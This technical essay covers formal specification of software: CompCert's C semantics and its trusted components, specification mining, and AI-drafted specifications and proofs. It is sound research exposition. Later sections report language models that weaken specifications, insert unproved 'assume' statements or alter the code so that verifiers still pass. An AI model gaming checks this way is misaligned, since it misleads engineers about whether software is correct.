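In 2009, the rules for CompCert's source language took up 1,100 lines of Rocq, out of 42,000 for the whole development, and an expert could read all 1,100. They covered Clight, a simplified form of C in which evaluating an expression never changes a variable. The rules represent memory as separate blocks and a pointer as the name of a block plus a distance from its start, so a pointer that runs off the end of one array never points into the next.

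The C standard gives only part of what a formal specification of C needs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard. In another 52 cases a compiler may choose among several results and need not choose consistently, and in 114 more it must document its choice. CompCert's developers had to settle many of these questions themselves, and their specification differs from the standard on some points.

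| Question | C standard | CompCert's rules |
|---|---|---|
| How large is a "long" integer? | The compiler decides | 4 bytes on 32-bit targets, 8 bytes on 64-bit ones |
| Can a plain "char" be negative? | The compiler decides | Yes on x86, no on PowerPC, Arm and RISC-V |
| What happens when a signed integer overflows? | Undefined | It wraps around, so 65536 × 65536 is 0 in 32 bits |
| What is x + (x = 1)? | Undefined | Either order of reading and writing x is acceptable |
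| May a program compare a pointer with one just past the end of an object? | Yes | Undefined in version 1.8.2, which Campbell tested |
| Can a request for memory fail? | Yes, and the program receives a null pointer | No, it always succeeds |

In CompCert, signed integers wrap around on overflow, whereas the C standard leaves the result undefined. Yang and colleagues found that GCC and other compilers treated (x+1)>x as always true, even though they computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest. A program that relied on wrapping could therefore work under CompCert and fail under GCC.

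The last two rows are more worrying, because CompCert's rules exclude things that C allows. Campbell discovered the limit on pointer comparisons only by testing, and could find no mention of it in the documentation. Careful programmers check for a null pointer after requesting memory, but under the memory rule an optimisation could wrongly remove that check as unnecessary and still have a valid proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, call this rule apparently unsound, but know of no optimisation in CompCert that exploits it.

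Following the standard to the letter would cause a different problem, because working programmers often don't follow it that closely. *CompCert gets a safe interpreter mode* (Cuoq, 2011) describes a memory-copying routine, advertised as portable, that began by moving a pointer to just before the block it pointed into, which is undefined behaviour. Anyone who formalises C has to decide whether to accept such code, and the standard doesn't settle how much common practice a useful specification should cover.

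### Six years of computing time

The best-known test of CompCert came from outside the project. Yang and colleagues, at the University of Utah, built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Their method needed no formal specification of C:

1. Csmith generates a program that avoids undefined behaviour and should therefore have a single correct result. The program ends by printing a checksum of its variables.
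2. Several compilers translate the program, and the testers run all the results.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually shows which.

Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. They tested CompCert for the equivalent of about six years on one processor.

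"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports six bugs that made CompCert produce wrong code, all in the front end, which reads C text and had not yet been verified. One concerned the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The bracketed part is always 0 or 1, so the correct signed comparison gives 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC returned 0, which is what an unsigned comparison gives, because it treats −1 as the largest 32-bit number. The bug did not contradict CompCert's correctness theorem, which started from Clight, because the mistake occurred in the translation from C to Clight.

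Two further bugs came from the specification of the machine. CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but that instruction has only 16 bits for the number, which must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert's formal description of PowerPC omitted this limit, so the proof was valid for an imaginary processor with wider instructions. The developers had assumed that the assembler, the separate tool that turns the compiler's text output into binary, would catch numbers out of range, and it did. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the same kind of mistake appeared later in CompCert's 64-bit Arm version and in CakeML, another verified compiler.

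After these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's implicit type conversions, where the front-end bugs had been. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. Yang and colleagues had found optimisation bugs in every other compiler, but none in CompCert. This is strong evidence that the verified passes are correct, although Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, function pointers or dynamic memory.

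Csmith also depended on its developers' reading of the standard. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C, by testing it with Csmith, and that Frama-C showed some of Csmith's programs had undefined behaviour after all.

### Running the specification

CompCert's developers needed a richer source language to prove more of the front end correct. Version 1.8 introduced CompCert C, in which expressions can change variables, as in ordinary C. Its rules allowed every order of evaluation that the C standard permits, but they also contained some new mistakes.

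Leroy had suggested in 2009 that experts could check the rules by reading them or by testing an executable version. Campbell built an executable version, an interpreter that runs a C program step by step according to the rules, with a proof that its steps match them. When the interpreter got stuck on a program that every compiler accepted, the error was probably in the specification.

The interpreter got stuck on an ordinary call through a function pointer because a rule checked for the wrong type. The compiler had the right check, so the error only meant that the theorem didn't cover such calls. The interpreter also failed on some of Csmith's supporting code, which used a conditional expression, `x ? a : b`, meaning "a if x is true, otherwise b". The standard requires the program to convert the chosen value to a type common to a and b, but CompCert's rules required the value to have that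 type already. When a was an 8-bit integer and b a 32-bit one, no rule applied if x was true.

The compiler still handled that example properly, because it holds both kinds of integer in 32 bits. Campbell then tried an integer for a and a floating-point number for b. Processors store these two types differently, and the compiler failed. A later stage detected the mismatch and reported an error, so the compiler produced no wrong code. But this was still a bug in a verified part of the compiler, and the proof had not ruled it out because the specification contained a matching mistake.

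Campbell next ran tests from GCC's collection, many of which target obscure parts of the standard. These revealed that rules for type conversions were missing and that global variables did not start at zero, as C requires them to. The developers fixed the bugs he had found in time for the next release, and Leroy added an interpreter to CompCert itself. It can explore every permitted order of evaluation for a short program, and it stops at the first undefined behaviour.

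Another way to test the rules is to use them in other proofs. Leroy proposed proving that they agree with independently written rules for C, such as those behind program-proof tools. Without such a proof, two formal versions of the same standard may differ. Gernot Heiser, whom Monniaux and Boulmé quote, said that one reason for checking GCC's output for seL4 instead of using CompCert was that nobody could be certain CompCert's assumptions about C matched those of the seL4 proofs.

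### What users still have to trust

The verified part of CompCert has grown to include a type checker and most of the parser, which works out the structure of C text. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are now proved. Monniaux and Boulmé used the project's record of corrections to examine everything else that has to be right.

| What users trust | What Monniaux and Boulmé report |
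|---|---|
| Rocq, which checks the proofs | About one critical bug a year, but very unlikely to matter by accident |
| The translation of Rocq code into the language OCaml, and OCaml's compiler | No known bug that made CompCert produce wrong code |
| Elaboration, which rewrites the parsed program as CompCert C | Two bugs, in rare cases |
| The rules for C | A flaw in how they treated some bit-fields, and the assumption that memory never runs out |
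| The rules for each processor | Several errors, including incomplete lists of the registers that an operation overwrites |
| The code that expands and prints assembly instructions | Most of the bugs, including faulty memory copying on four processor families |
| The assembler and linker | Outside tools, though AbsInt sells a checker for some processors |
| Agreement with code from other compilers | Comparisons by hand, with no formal definition |

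They found no bugs in the verified parts. The errors about registers had not yet caused any wrong code, but they could have. Some operations in CompCert's assembly language stand for several real instructions, which may use a register (one of the processor's few internal storage slots) as scratch space. For several processors, the rules omitted some of the registers that these operations overwrite. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the omitted registers, but a developer could have added a common optimisation that leaves a function's return address in one of them, proved it correct, and shipped a compiler that produced programs whose functions returned to the wrong address.

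Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that checking the assembly rules against real processors would be the most useful next step. Academic researchers have paid more attention to the first two rows of the table, where nobody had found a bug that affected CompCert's output.

Release notes show the same pattern before and after their study. CompCert 3.5 (2019) corrected the rules for a PowerPC register and for a flag that x86 processors set when comparing floating-point numbers. In both cases the compiler's output had been right, but "proved correct against the wrong specification". In February 2026, CompCert 3.17 fixed a missing type conversion in "switch" statements, close to the kind of mistake Csmith had found fifteen years earlier. The fault was again in elaboration, which still has no proof.

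People who take a specification from a standard inherit whatever the standard leaves undefined, and they make mistakes when they formalise the rest. CompCert's developers could find many of their mistakes by running C programs and comparing the results with those from other compilers. Someone formalising a traffic code for a self-driving car would also start from prose, but would have far less to test the translation against.

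One practical response is to rely on less of the standard. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in systems that shut down reactors. Engineers draw diagrams, a program turns these into C, and a separately written program checks that the C matches the diagram. The generated code stays within a subset of C that avoids the language's ambiguities. The expansion of memory copies was one of the places where Monniaux and Boulmé had found bugs in CompCert, and Berard and Kreckel helped to move most of that work into a proved pass. So far the change exists only in a separate version of CompCert, which Framatome has yet to adopt.

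Framatome can also say what its programs should do, because its engineers first draw diagrams of it. Much other software has neither a diagram nor a standard, and the fullest description of what it should do is its existing code.

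## Inferring specifications from running code and tests

Code that people have relied on for years must get most things right, so it contains a good deal of information about what its developers intended. Specification mining automatically recovers some of that information, as formal rules, from the code or from records of it running. Ammons, Bodik and Larus (2002) proposed it in *Mining Specifications*, noting that programmers had historically been reluctant to write such rules themselves. Verification tools could already search a program for violations of a rule, but somebody had to write the rule first.

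Mined rules are usually small. A typical one requires a program to close every file it opens, or to keep an index below the length of an array. Even several hundred of them fall well short of a complete description like seL4's. But they take little effort to produce, and a lot of software would otherwise have no formal specification.

### Learning the permitted order of calls

Ammons and colleagues assumed that a working program is debugged well enough to give strong hints about the correct rules. The project's summary, *Specification Mining*, states this as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

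Their tool looks for rules about the order in which programs may call the routines of a library. Network sockets, which programs use to exchange data, are a convenient example. A server creates a socket, binds it to an address, starts listening, and then accepts connections one by one. Each accepted connection gets its own socket, which the server reads from, writes to and finally closes. Accepting a connection before listening is a mistake. In outline, the tool could learn these rules as follows:

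1. It runs programs that use sockets and records every call, with its arguments and result.
2. It links calls that share a value. If "accept" returns socket 7 and a later "read" uses socket 7, they belong together, even if the server dealt with other connections in between.
3. It cuts the record into short scenarios of linked calls, and replaces particular values such as 7 with variable names so that it can compare scenarios from different runs.
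4. It builds a state machine, a diagram of states joined by permitted calls, that accepts the scenarios. When much the same calls tend to follow two states, it merges them. After one read or after five, a server will probably read, write or close next, so those states merge and the diagram gets a loop.
5. It removes the paths that few scenarios take.
6. A programmer examines the result and corrects it.

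The merging lets the tool generalise. Even if the recorded servers never read more than five times from one connection, the finished diagram allows any number of reads.

The pruning applies the maxim. Suppose 970 of 1,000 scenarios end by closing the socket and the other 30 end without closing it. The tool discards the path without a close, so the remaining diagram requires one. A verification tool can then flag the 30 exceptions. Some may be real leaks, while others may come from programs that were about to exit, when the operating system would have closed the socket anyway. Someone who knows the library has to decide which exceptions are leaks.

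Ammons and colleagues reported that the mined specifications captured the correct protocol and exposed serious bugs, though they described their experience as preliminary. Ammons later derived 17 specifications for X11, a windowing system whose libraries have more than 2,000 routines, and used them to find bugs in several widely distributed applications. Each specification covered a small part of the interface, so most of X11 still had no specification.

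### Learning from the values of variables

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks at values instead of calls. Daikon infers likely invariants, where an invariant is a fact that holds whenever a program reaches a certain point. An invariant at the start of a function is a candidate precondition, and one at the end is a candidate postcondition.

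Daikon infers invariants by elimination. It starts with a fixed list of forms that an invariant can take, such as "x is never 0", "x ≤ y", "y = ax + b" and "this array is in order". It fills in each form with the variables available at a point in the program, which produces a large number of candidates. It then checks the candidates against the recorded values and discards each one as soon as a value contradicts it. The remaining candidates were true in every recorded run.

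Ernst and colleagues tried this on textbook programs whose invariants they already knew. One program adds up the n elements of an array b and stores the total in s. They ran it on 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements, each element between −100 and 100. Daikon recovered the postcondition that s is the sum of b, but it also reported those limits on n and the elements as invariants. The limits are easy to trace to the tests because we know what adding up an array involves. In an unfamiliar program, Daikon's output would not show whether a limit of 13 was an accident of the tests or a real constraint, such as the size of a fuel rack.

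In 1999 Ernst and colleagues, in an earlier paper with the same title, had already warned that the accuracy of the invariants depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases. Daikon can do little about a bad set of tests, but it does try to remove candidates that survived by luck. Suppose the recorded values of x run from −4 to 5, and 0 never occurs. The range has 10 whole numbers in it. If all 10 were equally likely, each observation would miss 0 with probability 0.9. More generally, for a range of r values and n observations:

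P(0 never occurs by chance) = (1 − 1/r)ⁿ

With r = 10, the probability is about 35% after 10 observations, 12% after 20, and 1.08% after 43. It falls to 0.97% after 44, so with the threshold at 1%, which the user can change, Daikon would report "x is never 0" from the 44th observation on.

The weak point is the assumption that all values are equally likely. If x is 0 once in every thousand observations, the chance of not seeing a 0 in 44 observations is about 96%, and it takes 4,603 observations to bring that chance below 1%. After 44 observations, Daikon would probably report the false rule that x is never 0, and rare values are often the ones that cause trouble.

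Nimmer (2002), in *Automatic Generation and Checking of Program Specifications*, combined mining with a checker that tries to prove each mined candidate from the code. The limit of 13 elements would fail this check because nothing in the summing program enforces it. The check removes candidates that hold only because of the tests chosen. Those that remain correctly describe what the code does for every input, including what it does wrong.

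### How many mined rules are false

Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining with Few False Positives* (2009), report that earlier techniques had false-positive rates of 90 to 99%. At 95%, an engineer has to read twenty candidate rules, on average, to find a real one. Many false rules come from programmers' habits. If most programmers write a line to a log after opening a file, a mining tool may infer that opening a file requires logging.

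Weimer and Necula had made some progress in 2005 with *Mining Temporal Specifications for Error Detection*. They observed that programs often go wrong while handling errors, even when they behave correctly on ordinary paths. A rule that a program obeys on ordinary paths but sometimes breaks on error paths is therefore a good candidate specification, because the violations look like things programmers forget. They used this method to find 430 bugs in a million lines of Java. Filtering the candidates helped them more than ranking them.

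Le Goues and Weimer then considered how trustworthy each piece of code was, giving less weight to code that was duplicated, rarely tested or frequently rewritten. When they tuned the method to avoid false alarms, 5% of the inferred rules were false, and when they tuned it to find bugs, the rules exposed more than 250 violations.

Those are large improvements, but a low rate of false rules doesn't show how many true ones a miner missed. Miners also do best on rules that many programs share, such as closing what you open, and worse on rules specific to one project. The project's engineers presumably need those specific rules most, since textbooks already contain the shared ones.

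### When the code is wrong

Imagine a billing program that charges every customer for 31 days each month. Daikon would report that the number of days is always 31, and a checker would prove it. If the company used that specification to verify a replacement, the new program would have to overcharge people in February too. The specification agrees with the code because it came from the code. Unlike the seL4 team, the company has no second description, written separately, that could disagree with it. (Language models that draft specifications by reading faulty code can make the same mistake.)

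The usual reply is that code isn't wrong in the same way everywhere. Engler, Chen and colleagues, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), treated source code as evidence of what its programmers believed and looked for conflicting beliefs. Suppose a function reads memory through a pointer, then checks a few lines later whether the pointer is null. The read implies a belief that the pointer can't be null, which conflicts with the later check. Either the check is pointless or the read can crash, and a tool can report the conflict without knowing which is true.

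They also used statistics. If a kernel takes a certain lock before touching a variable 999 times out of 1,000, the remaining case is probably a bug. To decide which exceptions people should inspect first, they scored each rule by

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of places the rule could apply, e is the number that obey it, and p₀ is the share one would expect to obey it by coincidence. With p₀ at 0.9, a rule that holds 9 times out of 10 scores 0. One that holds 99 times out of 100 scores 3, and 999 out of 1,000 scores about 10.4. They found hundreds of bugs in Linux and OpenBSD with these methods.

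A cautious engineer might reasonably hesitate to base a safety case only on comparing code with common behaviour. The comparison works when there are many examples, but the billing program has only one function that counts days, so there is nothing to compare it with. And if every programmer makes the same mistake, that mistake is the common behaviour, so the comparison won't reveal it.

Sometimes people choose to treat an implementation as the definition anyway. Python has a reference manual, but according to Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does, CPython being the program that runs almost all Python code. They had AI agents copy its functions line by line into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. One of these functions works out how many numbers there are in a range. For a positive step, when the start is below the end,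 the formula is:

1 + (end − 1 − start) / step

Counting from 0 to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4 numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9). The Lean copy also reproduces how C's unsigned arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The agents tested each copy against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it.

Although a faithful copy contains the original's bugs, the project produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reports describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. To write a proof, the agents had to state what each function does in every case, including when an object changes a dictionary during a search for that object. They could then compare this behavior with expectations that did not come from the code. One such expectation, that Python code should not corrupt memory, needs no Python standard to justify it. So far 4,071 functions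 have passed review by a second agent, and the accepted work covers 16% of CPython.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that such projects are limited because a run driven entirely by a language model does not yet establish whether the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, a verification company, and are nonetheless enthusiastic about AI systems that find bugs by formalising code.

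### Taking rules from names and documentation

Function names, comments and documentation are often better evidence of what the programmer intended than the code itself. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that reads all of these, proposes properties the code should have, and tests each one on many automatically generated inputs.

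NumPy, a widely used numerical library, has a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive numbers. The agent tested for this property and found that the function sometimes returned negative numbers. Daikon could not have flagged the error, because a single negative value in its records would have eliminated "the result is positive" from its list. The agent's language model supplied knowledge from outside the program, which the billing example lacked.

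The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. Maaz and colleagues selected 50 to review and judged 56% valid and 32% both valid and worth reporting. Of the reports that a language model then scored highest, 86% were valid. These are percentages of bug reports, so they aren't directly comparable with the false-positive rates of mined rules.

One of the invalid reports concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent inferred that the result should always be a Sunday. The function can also return dates in the older Julian calendar, and in that mode it gives 30 March for 2026, which is Sunday 12 April in the modern Gregorian calendar. Python's date type assumes Gregorian dates, so it treats 30 March 2026 as a Monday. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended. Maaz and colleagues concluded that when code depends on an implicit assumption,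 only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

Even a true property may be too weak. Maaz and colleagues illustrate property-based testing with a sorting test that checks only that the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list passes it.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Existing tests are another source of specifications, with the advantage that a person wrote them to catch mistakes. A fuzz test is a small program that takes an arbitrary string of bytes and feeds it to a library. A fuzzer runs the test on a huge number of generated inputs and detects crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects.

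In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems. For each test, the specification was roughly:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally

Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test enters the code, in 123 libraries, and Rocq checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (assertions are checks that the test's author wrote into the test).

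Fuzzing can't come close to this coverage. There are about 18 quintillion possible eight-byte inputs, and a fuzzer testing a million per second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is some 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, and the work took a few weeks instead of years. The comparison makes the newer work look stronger than it is, because the seL4 theorem covers what every system call does, while these theorems mostly rule out certain behaviors. Still, the newer work covers 123 ordinary libraries, and nobody was going to spend years on a proof for each one.

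Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML library libexpat, allowed certain inputs to overflow a buffer. If a library needed a fix before the proof could succeed, the theorem applies to the fixed version, and users who have not updated still have the bug.

The theorems concern compiled machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust a compiler or a formal version of C. But each theorem covers only one compiled program, and most computers have x86 or Arm processors. RISC-V, like 64-bit Arm, does not interrupt a program that divides by zero, so a program that never crashes on RISC-V may crash when compiled for x86. The model also assumes a single thread, no dynamically linked libraries, a fixed amount of memory, and a Linux system and processor that behave as described. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and faulty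 hardware among the risks that the proofs leave out.

Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and components that users of the proofs have to trust. It has invited others to check them. Readers' time is best spent on the trusted components and the specifications, since Rocq has already checked the 180 million lines.

### What "does not crash" leaves unspecified

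Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, separates universal properties that every program should have, such as memory safety, from the rules of a particular program, such as "Every voter can only vote once" in a voting system. Work on memory safety cannot establish that the system follows this rule.

How much a theorem from a fuzz test rules out depends on the test's assertions. If a test of a compression library only decompresses its input, the theorem doesn't cover whether the output is right, so a library that always returned an empty file without crashing would satisfy it. If the test compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, the theorem covers that round trip for every input under 64 MB. This guarantee is much stronger, but a library that left all data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it. Deliberately planting such faults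 can show what a specification fails to exclude.

Specifying what compressed data should look like requires a description of the format. The widely used zlib compression format has one, called RFC 1950, and Claude produced a separate proof that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it. The standard is precise enough to make such a proof reasonable to attempt. For instance, the first two bytes of the compressed data, read as a single number, must be a multiple of 31. A common pair is 120 and 156, which gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, or 31 × 996. A library that left all data unchanged would fail this check on most files. The compressed data must also end with a checksum of the uncompressed data, calculated with an exact formula.

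RFC 1950 leaves the compression method to another document, RFC 1951, so a reader of the proof needs to know how much of RFC 1951 the proof's specification includes.

The project also generated an interpreter in Rust for part of Python, which had no comparable text, with a proof that the interpreter follows CPython's semantics. To check that the formal semantics matched CPython's actual behavior, the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases and differed in about 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases. This is good evidence that the formal semantics match CPython on the kind of program the generator produces, but weaker evidence for programs written by people.

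### Finding violations of unwritten rules

Most software has neither a standard nor tests that state its particular rules. If a shop's website accepts the same discount code twice, it doesn't crash, so a fuzzer can't detect the error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts between what software does and the implicit rules for how it should work. An oracle is any automatic way to recognise that something has gone wrong. A crash is an oracle for memory errors, but there is no general oracle for logic bugs.

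The researchers compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, testing them on historical bugs and in a search for new ones, and the simplest methods worked best. This suggests that finding bugs may not require elaborate machinery. The result is less help to someone who needs a specification, because a specification has to state the rule for all cases, and a bug report describes only one case in which the software broke it. A model can recognise a double discount as wrong without having worked out the shop's policy on refunds, staff discounts and gift cards.

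Reading code can also suggest a rule that is nearly true. In an example from *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a function that converts images between colour formats first calls a guard, which checks that the pixel format and the colour space use the same colour model. Matching models normally have the same number of channels (three for red, green and blue), so the memory operations that follow look safe. A language model that only reads the code therefore marks the function as secure. But the guard's branch for a wildcard format approves the request without comparing channel counts, so a malicious file can get past it. Someone who wrote down the inferred rule, "if the guard approves, the channel counts match", and tried to prove it would get stuck at that branch.

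## Having language models draft the specification

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. With a language model, an engineer who has never written a formal specification can have a draft in minutes. The usual procedure is:

1. The engineer gives the model a requirement in plain English, the code, or both.
2. The model writes a precondition and a postcondition. If the code has loops, it also writes loop invariants and other hints that the verifier needs.
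3. The verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification.
4. If the verifier reports an error, the model reads the report and revises its draft. The cycle repeats until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out.

The choice in step 1 matters because the code and the requirement contain different information. The code contains details that a proof needs, such as how each loop works and which memory it touches, but a model given only the code can do little better than Daikon and will include the code's bugs in the specification. The requirement describes what the code is meant to do but contains none of those details. A model given both must detect any conflict between them and follow the requirement.

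### When a passing proof is bad news

Suppose the billing program that always charges for 31 days came with a requirement to charge for the number of days in the month. A model that sees both might write any of these postconditions:

| Postcondition | Proof for the faulty program | Kind of specification |
|---|---|---|
| The result is the number of days in the month | Fails | Faithful |
| The result is always 30 | Fails | Wrong |
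| The result is between 28 and 31 | Succeeds | Weak |
| The result is always 31 | Succeeds | Misled |

If the code is wrong, a proof against a faithful specification should fail, and the failure leads the engineer to the bug. With either of the last two specifications, the proof would succeed despite the bug, because the weak one is too loose to rule the bug out and the misled one includes it. A failed proof is not much evidence that a specification is right either, as the second row shows.

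Most earlier studies gave models only correct programs and counted every completed proof as a success. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, used the four classes above to study programs that might be wrong. They took 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 human-written C programs for solving them. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the specifications with thinking mode off, and Frama-C attempted the proofs.

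For the correct programs, these are the shares of specifications that Frama-C could verify:

| What the model saw | All three models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 22.7% | 36.6% |
| Requirement and code | 18.5% | 25.2% |
| Requirement and function signature (the types of the inputs and output) | 9.3% | 10.4% |

Complicated code accounts for many of the failures. When the models were given only the code, 61% of their specifications passed for programs without branches or loops, but only 5% passed for programs with nested loops. Surprisingly, giving them the requirement as well made the results worse.

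One of the contest problems shows how that can happen. It concerns a rhombus made of square cells. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds every cell that shares a side with the previous shape, so the totals go 1, 5, 13. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1, which is right. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved this immediately, since it is the expression the program returns. When GPT-5.5 also had the requirement, it defined the total step by step, as the problem does:

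r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

It then required the program to return r(n). Proving this takes induction. One assumes the formula for n − 1 and adds 4(n − 1), which gives 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1. A student could do this, but Frama-C's automatic provers could not manage the induction, so verification failed.

The specification that failed is the better one. If the programmer had typed a plus for the minus and returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, a specification copied from the code would contain the same mistake and pass. The step-by-step version would expose the mistake at n = 1, where the program would return 5 instead of 1. So the 22.7% for code alone mostly shows that it is easy to prove that code matches a description of itself, not that models write better specifications without the requirement.

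### What happened with the faulty programs

For the 903 faulty programs, each model saw the requirement and the code, and nobody told it that the code was wrong.

| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid notation | 413 | 176 | 390 |
| Faithful, and the proof failed | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Wrong, and the proof failed | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Misled, and the proof succeeded | 48 | 27 | 36 |
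| Weak, and the proof succeeded | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that Wang and colleagues could class as faithful. They sorted the specifications automatically, by turning each one into run-time checks and trying it on up to 40 test cases. The results agreed only moderately with human analysis of a sample. GPT-5.5 tended to write elaborate specifications that this method couldn't handle, and some of its 303 unclassified specifications may be faithful. Its true share is therefore between 26% and 60%.

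Successful proofs were fairly rare for both faulty and correct programs, so faulty programs could still make up a substantial share of the passes. GPT-5.5's specifications passed 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. If half the programs an engineer checks are faulty, about one pass in eight would be for a faulty program. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same calculation gives nearly two in five.

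All three models produced more misled specifications than weak ones. Misled specifications are more worrying for someone reading the draft, because they can be as detailed and exact as faithful ones, whereas a weak specification such as "between 28 and 31" looks suspiciously vague.

### What repair does to a draft

If a repair loop stops only when the proof succeeds, the model may change a faithful specification to match faulty code. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a loop that can stop without a successful proof. The model first works out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then sees the code. After each proof attempt, a model acting as judge decides whether to continue, and it may accept a specification whose proof has failed.

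Separating the two stages achieved almost nothing without repair. With up to three rounds of repair, the number of verified specifications for correct programs rose from 277 to 364 out of 1,500, and the number of faithful ones for faulty programs rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709. But GPT-5.5 had 256 faithful specifications for faulty programs before repair and 251 after, with a peak after the first round. The judge could not reliably identify drafts that were already right, so later rounds spoiled some of them.

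Repair has a similar side effect in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A statement compiles if it is well-formed Lean, even if it doesn't match the textbook. The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each scored it at least 9 out of 10.

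When GPT-5.2 had a single attempt and no tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. This nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected from 9 to 76. Checking only whether Lean accepted a statement would not have separated the two groups.

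The full version of the agent, which could also search Lean's mathematical library and request drafts from a specialised model, compiled 87.2% of the statements, and the judges accepted 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of its 67 rejected translations were unfaithful. One textbook statement said that a non-empty set of square matrices must contain the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero, so in the Lean version the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The Lean version is therefore false, although it looks like a word-for-word translation, and a reader who didn't know that convention could not find the error by comparing it with the English.

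A high number of agent steps is a useful warning sign. Across the versions with error messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. The extra steps may not cause the errors, since hard statements presumably take longer, but a draft that has been repaired many times deserves a more careful reading.

Models have other ways to get past a verifier. Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, has an "assume" statement that makes it accept a claim without proof. A reviewer can at least find these statements by searching for the word. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that assume statements, along with lemmas that rested on unverified functions, hid weakened specifications that Verus still reported as verified.

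A model may also change the program it is asked to specify. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three older models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o) specify 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier that specialises in how programs use memory. Without a repair loop, 31.4% of the models' attempts verified, and 9% changed what the code did or broke it.

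Fan and colleagues also compared ways of stating the intended behaviour. The models weakened 116 of 2,727 contracts (preconditions and postconditions). Of those, 114 came from English descriptions, and weakening almost never happened when the input was already in VeriFast's notation. In the failed attempts they analysed, about 6% of the errors were faulty logic. The other 94% concerned VeriFast's syntax and its particular proof requirements, and newer models with a repair loop would probably avoid many of them. The weakened contracts are harder to dismiss because a verifier does not treat weakening as an error.

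### Translations that remove the error

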